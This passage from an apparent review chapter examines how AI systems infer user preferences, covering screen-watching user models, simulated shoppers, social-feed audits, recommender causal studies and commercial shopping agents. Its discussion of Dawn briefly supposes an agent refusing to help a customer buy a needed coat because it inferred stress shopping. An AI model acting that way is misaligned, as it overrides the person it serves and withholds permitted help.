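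A fixed profile makes such a test fair and repeatable, but also makes the simulated user more consistent than many people. A simulated user that bases every answer on one fixed ranking would never reverse a preference the way Lichtenstein and Slovic's casino players did.

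## Studies in which people judge what was inferred about them

Real people can read what a system has inferred about them and recognise a preference they had never put into words, which the simulated users in travel tests cannot do. The weakness of this kind of test is that people can easily see themselves in a description even when it is inaccurate.

### Describing what people do

In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) built a system that watches what a person does on a computer. A language model reads emails or screenshots and writes statements about the user, each with a confidence score from 1 to 10. If a wedding invitation is on the screen, "User is invited to friend's wedding" gets a 10, while the guess that the user needs to buy or rent a suit gets a 4.

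When a new statement resembles older ones, the system retrieves the older ones and rewrites them all together. For example, one of the researchers looked at ice cream recipes while writing, and later sent some to a colleague during a meeting. The system merged two statements, each with a confidence of 6, into a new statement that the user is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes, and gave it a confidence of 10.

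Eighteen people ran the system on their last 200 emails, and each judged ten of its statements. They marked 76% as accurate. A simpler version that processed each email separately, with no retrieval or rewriting, scored 74%, so most of the accuracy came from how the language model interpreted individual emails.

The confidence scores matter more for an agent that has to decide whether to act or ask. Shaikh and colleagues evaluated them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the statement is accurate, 0 if not). A lower score is better. The full system scored 0.17, which they call well calibrated, but a system that assigned 76% confidence to every statement would have scored 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.18. In a second study, five people ran the system on their screens for five days and judged 79% of the sampled statements accurate.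 The Brier score was 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.25 a system would get by assigning 50% to every statement.

Most of this error was underconfidence, which would make an agent ask too often rather than buy too soon. In the email study, every statement with a confidence of 10 was accurate. An agent that acted only on those statements would have made no mistakes there, but it would have ignored much of what the system had correctly inferred.

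Some errors came from treating other people's messages as evidence about the user. One participant's profile included an interest inferred, with fairly high confidence, from a phishing email. Shaikh and colleagues had excluded the promotions folder, so a system that read a whole inbox could wrongly infer many more interests from advertising.

One participant in the second study enjoyed planning trips, and the system had inferred this from their screen. It offered a few ideas for their honeymoon schedule and left the rest alone, which the participant liked. People who ask for an itinerary rarely say how much of the planning they want to keep for themselves.

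### Grouping behaviour into motives

Statements like these mostly report what people do. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, wanted to infer why they do it, citing the inversion problem. Their method, which they developed at Stanford, works in four steps:

1. A program takes screenshots as the person types and clicks. A model that can read images transcribes them and summarises the person's actions, ten screenshots at a time.
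2. A language model turns the summaries into observations. Its instructions tell it to concentrate on actions such as pausing, deleting and switching between programs, because someone who reads a sad article isn't necessarily sad.
3. Another model looks through one day's observations for ones that conflict or recur. From each group it writes a motive, with a short explanation and a list of the supporting observations.
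4. The same model then treats the motives from each day as its new material and groups them again. It looks for motives that recur across days, ones that appear only in certain settings, and ones that contradict each other.

The result is a short list of motives, each with the settings it applies to and a trail of evidence back to the original observations. (The name comes from the shape of these links, which cross like a lattice.)

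The grouping allows one observation to support several motives and one motive to draw on many observations. Zhao and colleagues give the example of someone juggling administrative tasks, which suggests a habit of taking on too much if the person has also volunteered for extra work in the laboratory, but procrastination if they also have several urgent projects unfinished. A method that put each observation in a single group would have to choose between these readings at the start. Some observations support almost every motive, and others support none.

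Ordinary clustering also tends to group behaviour by subject. When Zhao and colleagues applied it to the records of a user they call Amy, it produced groups such as travel logistics. The lattice linked three actions that looked less alike. Amy had asked ChatGPT to check her results, had written in her paper about people relying too much on AI, and had pasted part of that paper into Gemini to turn her notes into prose.

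The same approach might help with the traveller who dislikes large hotels. Suppose they also book restaurants for early evening and visit museums on weekday mornings. A system that connected these habits might infer that they dislike crowds, and avoid recommending a packed food hall in Lisbon as well as a 400-room hotel. But the inference could be wrong. If the traveller keeps early hours because of a small child, for instance, the same mistake could affect all of these recommendations.

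### How people rated the motives

Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days. They then rated motives from the lattice alongside plain observations from Shaikh and colleagues' system, giving 174 ratings on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). A typical observation was that one man used a particular timer website when he worked. The corresponding motive was that his use of productivity tools showed that he intended to work, but he often turned to them only after tasks had piled up.

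On average, motives scored 1.17 for depth and observations scored −0.37. The difference is large, but the question favoured the motives. People rated whether a statement revealed something important about "who I am, not just what I do", and the comparison system mainly describes what people do.

Motives scored lower for accuracy, at 1.30 compared with 1.72. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the added depth did not reduce accuracy, because the difference was not statistically significant on their main test (p = 0.08), although it was on another (p = 0.04). With so few participants, a non-significant result is weak evidence that there was no loss. The published figures imply that the loss was plausibly between zero and about 0.9 points. People still agreed with most of the motives, but the best estimate is that interpretation reduced accuracy somewhat.

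The interviews offer better evidence that the method can find things people have never put into words. One participant said an inferred motive described something she had often discussed with her spouse but had never expressed so well, and guessed that a therapist would need several meetings to reach it. The system inferred that another participant judged himself by external measures. He knew he checked Instagram likes, competitive programming rankings and other people's salaries, but had never connected the three.

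In other cases, the system misinterpreted the behaviour. It inferred that the time one man spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research, and treated this as a problem. "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" he wondered in response. He agreed that the two activities competed, but not that this was bad for him. A recording of his screen could not have shown whether it was, because it would look the same whether cooking was a distraction from his work or the best part of his week.

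A student said several statements about her were skewed because the system had watched her only during spring break. A travel agent that observed a customer for four days might make the same mistake if those days fell during a house move or a business trip. Grouping motives across days helps only if the days differ enough to show which motives are temporary.

### Would the description fit someone else?

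People tend to accept vague, general descriptions of personality as accurate accounts of themselves in particular. Psychologists call this the *Barnum effect*, after the showman P. T. Barnum. In the classic demonstration, published in 1949, Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality description, which each student believed was an individual assessment. They rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

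According to *Personality assessment usage and mental health among Chinese adolescents*, people accept such descriptions more readily when the content is positive and the source seems scientific. A system that has analysed someone's screen for four days probably seems more authoritative than a horoscope. Several of Shaikh and colleagues' participants compared their profiles to a BuzzFeed personality test, and one recommended using the system "instead of asking for zodiac signs or MBTIs" (the Myers-Briggs personality test). That participant meant this as praise, but researchers first noticed the Barnum effect in astrology.

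The lattice is vulnerable to this problem partly because of its instructions. Zhao and colleagues told the model to look for tensions and contradictions and to produce at least three insights, whatever the person had been doing. The resulting insights are often that someone does one thing in some circumstances and the opposite in others. For example, one participant supposedly acts decisively when helping other people but avoids decisions about her own career, which could be true of many people applying for a PhD.

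The raters were similar to one another, which makes it even more likely that a description of one would also fit others. Eight of the nine were graduate students in computer science, the ninth was a research assistant, and all used language models several times a day. The finding that someone pursues many commitments without a clear focus may be accurate for most of them.

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Shaikh and colleagues used a simple control, which would have been to mix in motives inferred from another participant without saying which were which. If people had rated their own motives at 1.30 and a fellow student's at 1.0, most of the apparent accuracy would reflect what graduate students have in common. A rating of −1 for the fellow student's motives would clearly show that the method was detecting something about the individual. Researchers could also ask people to pick their own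 profile out of nine, where guessing would succeed 11% of the time.

This objection applies less to plain observations, because a statement that someone is applying for a PhD in 2025 or uses a particular timer website would be wrong about most other people. The observations' score of 1.72 is therefore stronger evidence of accurate inference than the motives' score of 1.30.

The Barnum effect probably does not explain all the agreement with the motives. Many were unflattering, which should make people less willing to accept them, and participants did reject some. One woman denied that pressure at work was why she browsed social media or booked personal appointments. But the ratings do not show how much of the agreement was specific to each person.

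A shopping system can reduce the problem by replacing a description with a prediction that could fail. Instead of telling a traveller "You value authentic experiences", which would please almost anyone, it can say "You will choose the twelve-room guesthouse over the tower, even if it costs €20 more". That prediction would not fit everyone, and the traveller's choice can show that it is wrong.

### Acting on the motives

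Zhao and colleagues also used the motives to guide an agent named Dawn. It inferred motives from three days of screen recordings and looked for tasks in the final day's recording. For each task, it selected the two most relevant motives and proposed two actions. A baseline agent proposed two actions using only facts about the task, for example that the user was writing a grant proposal with her adviser. Twelve new participants, all students, rated 140 proposed actions for 35 tasks on a scale from 1 to 7.

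| What participants rated | Dawn | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for the immediate task | 4.87 | 4.87 |
| How well the action met underlying needs | 4.60 | 3.84 |
| Novelty | 3.59 | 3.16 |

The difference in how well the proposals met participants' needs was statistically significant, but the difference in novelty was not. Participants gave 40% of Dawn's proposals a 6 or 7 for meeting their needs, twice the share for the baseline. They gave 14% of Dawn's proposals a 1 or 2.

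For a student writing a report, the baseline offered to draft an outline. Dawn had inferred that the student switched between apps when work felt uncertain, so it offered to divide the report into small tasks with scheduled breaks. For a student preparing a research presentation, the baseline again offered an outline, while Dawn offered a list of questions that the examining committee might ask.

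These are good suggestions, but many students would welcome practice questions before facing a committee. The baseline had no comparable information about the person, so the study cannot separate the value of knowing this student's motives from the value of thinking about students' needs in general. Giving Dawn another participant's motives would have tested that too. The study also did not compare Dawn with an agent guided by plain observations, so it does not show that motives are a better basis for action.

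Participants rated the proposals before seeing any results. Zhao and colleagues had the agents carry out a sample of the proposals. The agents completed 72% of these, and the average quality was slightly below the middle of the scale. One grant application contained outdated material from the participant's files.

None of the 35 tasks was a purchase or a holiday. Someone can ignore a suggested work schedule without losing anything, so a high rating for one is little evidence of whether they would want the same system to spend their money. An agent that infers a customer shops to relieve stress might refuse to help with a coat they needed. Zhao and colleagues recognise the risk of paternalism and suggest letting users edit the proposed actions or supply the initial idea.

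### Imitating a particular shopper

If a profile captures what someone wants, an agent with that profile should make choices the person would accept. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing this. Forty people in the United States used Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, for two tasks each. Some looked for a monitor and an outfit for a summer wedding, and the others looked for an office chair and a hiking jacket. They added their choices to the cart but did not have to buy them.

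Sun and colleagues then built an agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) to imitate each shopper. The agent's profile included the person's age, income, shopping habits, personality traits and description of their daily routine, along with priorities the researchers had inferred from how the person shopped. Each agent repeated the person's two tasks on Amazon with Rufus.

The agent and its human counterpart chose the same product in one of 80 pairs, or 1.3%. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as about 2%.) Amazon sells so many monitors that an agent could choose a suitable one without matching the person's exact choice. In one pair, the person chose a 27-inch 4K monitor from LG and the agent chose one from MSI. Someone with no brand preference might have been happy with either.

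A better standard is how often two different people chose the same product. Among the human shoppers, 23% of selections were duplicates. About 20 people did each task, so two people picked at random would have matched at least 1.2% of the time (0.23 ÷ 19). On this rough estimate, an agent with a detailed profile of someone was about as likely to choose that person's product as a stranger doing the same task was. One match is too little data for a precise comparison, but there is no sign that the profile helped to predict the product.

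The agents also clicked on more recommended products than people did (1.9 per session, compared with 1.2) and asked more of the follow-up questions that Rufus suggested. Their sequences of actions had little in common with those of the people they imitated. Agents and people usually agreed on whether to put something in the cart, but every human participant did so, so an agent could match them by always adding something.

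People rated their satisfaction with their own choice at 4.5 out of 5, and the agents rated theirs at 3.97. The agents' rating came from a language model answering a survey question while playing a role, so it does not measure how satisfied the person would have been with the agent's choice. That is what matters to someone who lets an agent shop for them. Sun and colleagues could have measured it by showing each participant the monitor or jacket the agent chose beside the one they chose themselves.

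The written comments also differed. Agents almost always praised Rufus for its speed and organisation. People did too, but some complained that they could see fewer options than in an ordinary search, and one was frustrated when Rufus got their gender wrong and showed them the wrong clothes. A company that tested its assistant only on simulated customers could easily miss such complaints.

### Posts people react to and posts they want

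*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) audited Twitter's main feed in February 2023 by asking 806 users about the posts it selected for them. The feed ranked posts by how likely the user was to reply, share, linger or otherwise engage.

A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, hiding them from view during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked, for each post, whether the person wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. The recent posts served as a baseline that reflected people's own choices of whom to follow, without the algorithm's ranking.

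Overall, people wanted the algorithm's posts slightly more than the recent posts used as a baseline, by 0.06 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a post from the algorithm would be rated higher than a baseline post about 52 times in 100. For political posts, people wanted the algorithm's selection less than the baseline, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political posts also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations.

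Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the service. By that measure alone, the algorithm was a clear improvement, but users reported almost no benefit overall and a worse selection of political posts.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty posts by what the person said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it dropped posts from the other political side and attacks on the person's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds.

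*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why engagement can mislead. It compared the values that 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values the algorithm amplified were negatively correlated with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

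The likely cause is that people reply to posts they disagree with. The posts that users liked or shared matched their values fairly well. Those they replied to matched less well, and for Democrats ran slightly against their values. X may give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues had engagement records with usable labels from only 149 people and did not test this explanation experimentally. If the explanation is right, the algorithm counts an objection as a strong sign of interest. Recommenders' confidence weights have the same weakness, because they indicate how strong a signal is but assume it is positive.

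Both studies concern social media posts, which are free to read and invite people to argue. Shoppers have much less reason to book a hotel they object to. Clicks and viewing time on a travel site are more like engagement with posts, since someone may spend ten minutes reading appalled reviews of a hotel they would never book. A travel site could use a similar design to test how well these signals match what customers want to see. It would mix hotels from two lists, one ranked by predicted clicks and one by price, and ask customers which ones they want to see.

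## Evidence from deployed recommenders and shopping agents

A preference that a system infers, and that people recognise as their own, may be one they were about to act on anyway. Someone who buys winter gloves online and then clicks on a recommended hat may have come to the site for both. In that case, the recommendation saves them a search but does not uncover a want they would otherwise not have acted on. To tell whether a recommendation has uncovered such a want, researchers have to estimate what the same people would have done without it, which requires data from systems in everyday use.

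### Clicks that would have happened anyway

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) estimates how much of the traffic to Amazon's product pages was caused by its recommendations. The study used the browsing records of 2.1 million people who installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their history. These people made 23.4 million visits to Amazon product pages between September 2013 and May 2014, and codes in the web addresses showed how they reached each page. About 30% of the visits came from clicks on recommendations. Earlier estimates had credited recommenders with all such traffic.

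Sharma and colleagues divided the clicks into two types. A *causal click* takes someone to a page they would not otherwise have visited, while a *convenience click* takes them to a page they would have reached anyway, for example by searching. The two look identical in a log, so the researchers looked for days when visits to one product suddenly rose while interest in the products recommended beside it stayed the same.

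Suppose the page for the gloves normally gets 100 visits a day, and 12 of those visitors click on the hat. (These numbers are invented to match the study's overall results.) One day a television presenter wears the gloves, and the page gets 1,100 visits. The number of people who go straight to the hat's page does not change, so the programme has not made people want hats. Clicks from the gloves to the hat rise to 42. The recommendation must have caused the extra 30, which gives a causal click rate of

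$$\frac{42-12}{1100-100} = 3\%$$

At that rate, 100 visits on an ordinary day produce three causal clicks. Visitors made 12 clicks in all, so at most a quarter were causal and at least three quarters were for convenience. These are limits because the calculation applies the 3% to all 100 visitors, including those who were going to look for the hat anyway.

Direct visits to a recommended product are the crucial check, because they can show whether interest in it rose independently of the recommendation. In 2013, for example, the writer George Saunders promoted a new book on television. Some people who then visited its Amazon page clicked through to his older books, but the interview may have made them curious about all his work. Sharma and colleagues therefore discarded a jump in traffic if direct visits to any recommended product had varied during the week by more than 30% of the size of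 the jump. In the remaining 4,300 or so cases, roughly 3% of the extra visits led to a click on a recommendation. The researchers concluded that at least 75% of recommendation clicks would probably have happened without the recommendation.

If recommendations account for 30% of visits and cause a quarter of those, they cause about 8% of all visits. Sharma and colleagues point out that this is close to the result of a 2012 experiment on a Latin American shopping site, in which a random selection of the 600,000 participants saw recommendations and viewed 5% to 9% more pages than the rest.

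The Amazon estimate could still be too low. People who arrive because of a television programme may care only about the gloves, although these crowds were, if anything, more interested in the product's category than usual visitors. The strict filter also favoured products whose recommendations attracted little interest. A follow-up paper, *Split-door criterion* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2016), dropped the requirement for a sudden crowd and used any period in which traffic to one product varied independently of direct visits to the product recommended beside it. This gave a more representative sample. The paper estimated that 50% to 80% of recommendation traffic would have happened anyway, depending on the type of product.

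So between a fifth and a half of the clicks took people to something they would not otherwise have looked at. The toolbar data did not identify purchases, so we can't tell whether people wanted what they found. The 2015 study also covered only the "Customers who bought this also bought" list, which was not personalised. It tested how well Amazon matched products with one another, and provides little evidence of how well Amazon understood any one shopper.

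### When recommendations change what people watch

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, modelled what two million American Netflix users chose each day from about 7,000 titles, then used the model to simulate replacing Netflix's personalised recommender with simpler ones. Recommending the most popular titles to everyone would reduce engagement by 12%, and recommending titles at random would reduce it by 16%. Matrix factorisation, which Netflix used ten years earlier, would reduce it by only 4%. To check the model, the researchers randomly showed people more or less of certain kinds of title. The model's predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

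Zielnicki and colleagues also compared people who received a recommendation for a title with average users who did not. The first group was much more likely to watch it, but 51% of the difference arose because Netflix recommends titles to people who are likely to watch them anyway. Another 7% came from the effect a recommendation has on anybody, and 42% from its larger effect on the people Netflix had chosen. That 42% is fairly good evidence that a recommender can detect preferences people had not acted on, because the same recommendation had more influence on people whose viewing history pointed to a match.

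Netflix employed or paid all of these researchers. They treat engagement as a measure of value to the company and make no precise claim about what recommendations are worth to users.

In a later experiment with 8.5 million users, described in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) found that better recommendations increased total viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. The most obscure titles gained very little. Collaborative filtering would tend to produce this pattern, since it has almost no data on a film that hardly anyone has watched. If hotels work the same way, a better recommender would help our traveller find a guesthouse with 200 reviews, but probably not one that opened last month.

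Recommenders can also miss a preference because they never test for it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform's campaign to get people to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities telling viewers to get some rest in its rankings. A randomly chosen group of users was eligible for the boost. Their late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and their overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

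Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content. These users had few chances to respond to it, so the recommender had little data with which to correct its estimate. When they watched the campaign's reminders, the recommender learned from their behaviour and showed them more celebrity videos. A hotel site could make the same mistake with a business traveller who has only seen large hotels in the search results. Showing the traveller a few guesthouses might reveal a preference for them that more clicks on large hotels never would.

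The researchers describe this as uncovering hidden demand and improving the match between users and content, and their evidence is that people watched more. In Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model, longer sessions can also mean that people find it harder to stop. That explanation seems at least as likely for someone watching celebrity videos at 3 a.m. after a reminder to sleep.

### Randomised tests of shopping assistants

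Amazon's list and Netflix's home page are used to choose what to show, while assistants built on language models can also answer questions, rewrite searches and write sales messages. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven experiments that a large international shopping platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. The platform provided detailed sales data for five of them. Prices stayed the same for both groups in each experiment.

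| What the language model did | Size of experiment | What the comparison group got | Change in sales | Change in return rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered questions before purchase | 44,614 customers | A message that no help was available | +16.3% | No clear change |
| Translated searches and clarified their meaning | 1.8 million customers | Basic translation | +2.9% | No clear change |
| Wrote product descriptions | 4.8 million customers | Human-written text, or none | +2.1% | −3.9% |
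| Wrote marketing notifications | 13.7 million customers | Standard human-written messages | +1.6% (not statistically significant) | −11.4% |
| Rewrote titles for Google adverts | 1.2 million products | Original titles | −4.5% (not statistically significant) | Not available |

The 16.3% gain is relative to no service at all. The chatbot did about as well as human staff, and customers who got the chatbot with human backup spent 11.5% more than those who got only human staff, though that difference was only borderline significant. Much of the gain therefore came from offering any help at all. These customers had also started the conversation themselves, so the chatbot was mostly responding to needs they had stated.

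The gains came from more people buying, while the average amount per buyer stayed about the same. New and infrequent customers gained the most, perhaps because they had more trouble finding what they wanted.

Fang and colleagues found no sign that the extra sales increased dissatisfaction. Return rates fell or did not clearly change, and the share of positive ratings rose by 4.5% in the chatbot experiment, again with borderline significance. The 11.4% drop in returns after the marketing notifications needs some caution. Only about 40% of the customers in that group received messages written by the model. If the other 60% behaved as usual, returns must have fallen by about 28% among recipients, which is a surprisingly large effect for the wording of a notification.

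Two large Chinese retailers have since tested AI search. JD.com ran a two-week test on 10% of its traffic, and *CogSearch* (2026) reports that giving shoppers access raised the share who bought something by 0.41%. For harder decisions, such as choosing gifts or comparing products, the increase was over 30%. But shoppers with access also typed 25% more long requests, so the people asking for gift ideas may have differed between the two groups. Someone who describes the recipient's hobbies in a search may already be close to buying.

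*LEAPS* (2026) describes a system that improved the results for conversational searches in a month-long test on Taobao in July 2025. Shoppers clicked on 11.9% of the products they saw, up from 9.4%. The test measured clicks and the number of relevant results but not purchases.

The evidence for travel is much thinner. *Persuasive or Neutral?* (Jirpongopas, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on Tern, a travel-planning service whose users could chat with an AI assistant about their itinerary. The assistant had instructions to sound like an enthusiastic hotel concierge for one group, to be neutral and expressionless for another, and had no instructions about tone for a third. Among the 282 people who chatted with it, 13 of 86 in the enthusiastic group subscribed, as did 15 of 105 in the neutral group and 5 of 91 in the third group.

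Two opposite tones had almost the same effect, which is odd. The third group had only five subscribers, so a few more would have closed most of the gap. The published statistics for the neutral group are also inconsistent, with a p-value of 0.024 but a confidence interval that includes zero. The click rate on links that earn Tern a commission was about 20% in every group. If the difference in subscriptions is real, it came from how the assistant wrote, since the underlying model and the rest of the instructions were the same for everyone.

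### What a rise in sales leaves out

An assistant can raise sales by helping customers find things they want, talking them into things they don't want, bringing forward purchases they would have made later, or taking sales from other shops. Fang and colleagues could not separate the effect of better information from that of more persuasive writing, partly because the platform did not share the chatbot's conversations.

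Returns are a useful check, but they can miss regret among the people who matter most. In the chatbot experiment, the share of customers who bought something rose from about 6.0% to 7.3%. So out of every 100 buyers who had the chatbot, about 82 would have bought anyway and 18 would not. Suppose the 82 return 10% of their purchases and the 18 return 20%. The overall return rate is then

$$0.82 \times 10\% + 0.18 \times 20\% = 11.8\%$$

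The extra buyers are twice as likely to return items, but the overall return rate rises by less than two percentage points. With only about 3,100 buyers in the experiment, a change that small could easily be due to chance. Fang and colleagues also warn that people may keep items they dislike because returning them is too much trouble, which seems especially likely with orders from abroad.

Unlike a shopper who can return a product, a traveller can cancel a room before the trip but cannot return it after finding that it is noisy. Low cancellation rates therefore show that few people changed their minds in advance, but they are weak evidence of whether people enjoyed the stay. Reviews, repeat bookings and surveys after the trip would be better evidence.

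Booking Holdings, the owner of Booking.com, reported in 2025 that travellers who used its AI tools were more likely to book, cancelled less and were more satisfied. Hospitality Today's *AI-assisted hotel bookings convert better* (2025) describes this as early usage data from the company. If travellers chose whether to use the tools, these differences may come from the kind of people who used them.

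Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, examined 31 million users of Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform. The 6.1% who had tried its AI assistant, Wendao, spent more than twice as long on the platform as the rest (797 minutes against 355) and made more than twice as many searches (150 against 67). When people alternated between chatting and searching for hotels, 43% of their planning episodes ended in an order, compared with 18% when they only chatted. People who alternated made a median of 150 hotel searches, so they were probably more serious about travelling in the first place. The difference in orders therefore does not show that adding searches to a chat more than doubles the chance of a booking.

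The same records do suggest that travellers use an assistant when their plans are still vague. Questions about attractions made up 42% of requests, and people typically chatted about halfway through a planning episode, well before they ordered anything. Yan and colleagues think chatting helps people express needs that are hard to reduce to keywords. If so, assistants have more opportunity than search boxes to detect preferences that travellers have never stated, and to shape preferences that are not yet formed.

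Even an honest and accurate assistant can leave shoppers worse off. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) analyses a theoretical market in which an AI assistant ranks products correctly and prices fall. Under some conditions, shoppers as a group still lose, because some of them buy products that suit them less well than what they would have bought without the assistant. The outcome depends on which products the platform offers for comparison. For example, a traveller could get an accurate ranking of five large hotels, at a good price, but never see a guesthouse that would have suited them better.

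### What the agents on sale can do

OpenAI launched its Dots agents for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in September 2026 and extended them to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they can complete tasks on a user's computer without waiting for a request. OpenAI's announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, claims that they learn what matters to users and find ways to help before anyone asks. In one of its examples, a Dot detects that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. In another, it detects a rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal.

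These examples require very little knowledge of the individual. Almost everyone would like $300 back, so the Dot only has to notice the opportunity. A third example, finding flats that match the user's budget and preferences, is closer to choosing a hotel in Lisbon, but there the Dot only watches for suitable flats.

Dots shop through ChatGPT Wallet, which gives them a payment token instead of the user's card details. According to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. Wallet was at first available only to Pro subscribers in the United States. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Plus subscribers there now have it too, and that Dots can also sign in to websites with passwords the user has stored.

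A Dot can therefore start shopping unprompted, but with Wallet the user still decides whether to pay. Under the earlier calculation of when an agent should ask, requiring approval makes sense for a €400 room, where a wrong guess is expensive, but less sense for a weekly order of milk. Steele reports that OpenAI expects people to delegate more of the process over time.

Asking people to approve purchases protects them from ones they would reject on sight, but it is much less useful for discovering what they would have liked best. A traveller who is shown one acceptable large hotel and asked for a fingerprint may well approve the booking, even if they would have chosen a guesthouse had the agent shown them both. In a log of approved purchases, that booking would look like a preference for large hotels.

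Dots' main rival is Muse, which Meta launched on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents it as a private agent that helps people reach their goals and suggests ideas unprompted. According to Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (2026), Muse can book, buy and negotiate for its users, and Meta promises to keep their conversations away from advertising. CBS News reported in *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* that Muse was at the top of Apple's App Store by late September.

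Meta said in October that more than 10 million people had used Muse. More than a quarter of them used it for shopping, with an average order of $200, according to the Thai news site PostToday (2026), which reported the company's figures. That would be at least 2.5 million shoppers in about six weeks. These figures show that people are willing to buy through an agent, but they don't measure whether people were happy with what they bought.

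Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps to complete a sale. Keeping conversations out of advertising removes one reason to steer shoppers, but the fee creates another, since Meta would earn nothing when Muse advises someone not to buy.

Travel companies mostly describe tools that help people plan trips but leave them to make the bookings. According to a promotional article from OpenAI, Booking.com built its AI Trip Planner to reach customers who were still working out what they wanted. Booking.com's chief technology officer gives the example of a deliberately cheesy romantic getaway, since a search page has no filter for heart-shaped beds or Elvis impersonators. In this example, the customer has already stated the preference, and the difficulty is finding a match.

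Trip.com Group, which owns Ctrip, claims its planner can produce a full, bookable itinerary from a single picture or three answers (destination, length and style of travel), according to Skift's article *Trip.com's AI Looks to Shrink Planning Work*. The company says the planner combines these with live prices, availability and millions of internal signals. In the Behavior2Trip tests, the agent needed about five rounds of questions on hard cases when it lacked the traveller's history, but three answers may be enough for a trip that someone will go on to edit. Skift concludes that Trip.com still has to show that less planning leads to better trips.

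Other tools help customers after they have searched. Airbnb's support bot handles 40% of customer queries, and the company is adding cards that let guests change a booking inside the chat, according to EMARKETER's *Travel brands use AI to speed decisions*. On Vrbo, a holiday rental site, a chatbot answers questions about a property from its listing and reviews.

These companies' assistants work on their own platforms, whereas Dots and Muse have to shop on other companies' sites. Steele notes that some retailers and service providers ban AI agents, which limits both where an agent can shop and what it can learn about a person. Ctrip can connect a customer's chats with their searches, the hotel pages they opened and everything they booked. An outside agent that works from someone's email might find the booking confirmation but not the thirty hotels they looked at and rejected. Airbnb's training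 method shows how informative those rejections can be.

The platform's assistant also lacks some information about the traveller. If the traveller has emailed a friend that they never want to stay in a big hotel again, an agent with access to their email could read that, but a booking site would have to infer it from clicks.

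## What agents buy when the shopper leaves the choice open

When a traveller asks for "a hotel in Lisbon for three nights", dozens of hotels fit the request. An agent that can't see the traveller's emails or clicks needs some other basis for choosing among them. Researchers have used mock shops to find out what that basis is, changing one detail of a listing at a time and checking whether the agent's purchase changes.

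### Eight products and no requirements

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a mock online shop called ACES. In each test, the agent saw a page of eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one. The agent was told in its prompt that the shopper had no particular requirements, so it should judge what would work well for a typical person. The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025, without extended reasoning.

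In one test, the researchers shuffled the positions of eight fitness watches 1,000 times and changed nothing else. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one watch 45% of the time, and the other two models did so about 25% of the time. Random choice would give 12.5%. The agents therefore favoured some watches, but not very consistently. An agent that always judged the same watch best for a typical person would have bought it all 1,000 times.

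To find out what else affected the choice, the researchers also varied prices, ratings, review counts and tags at random. They then fitted a *logit model*, which gives each product $j$ a score $U_j$ that adds up the contributions of its position, tags, price and so on. The probability that the agent buys it is

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

If a change adds $\beta$ to a product's score, it multiplies the odds of selection by $e^{\beta}$. (The odds are the probability that the agent buys the product divided by the probability that it doesn't.) For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row added 1.224 to the score, which multiplies the odds by about 3.4. The multiplier was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, so a multiplier of 3.4 makes them 3.4 to 9, or about 27%. The same conversion works for the other changes:

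| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Gets the shop's "Overall Pick" tag | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Gets a "Sponsored" tag | 9% | 8% | 8% |

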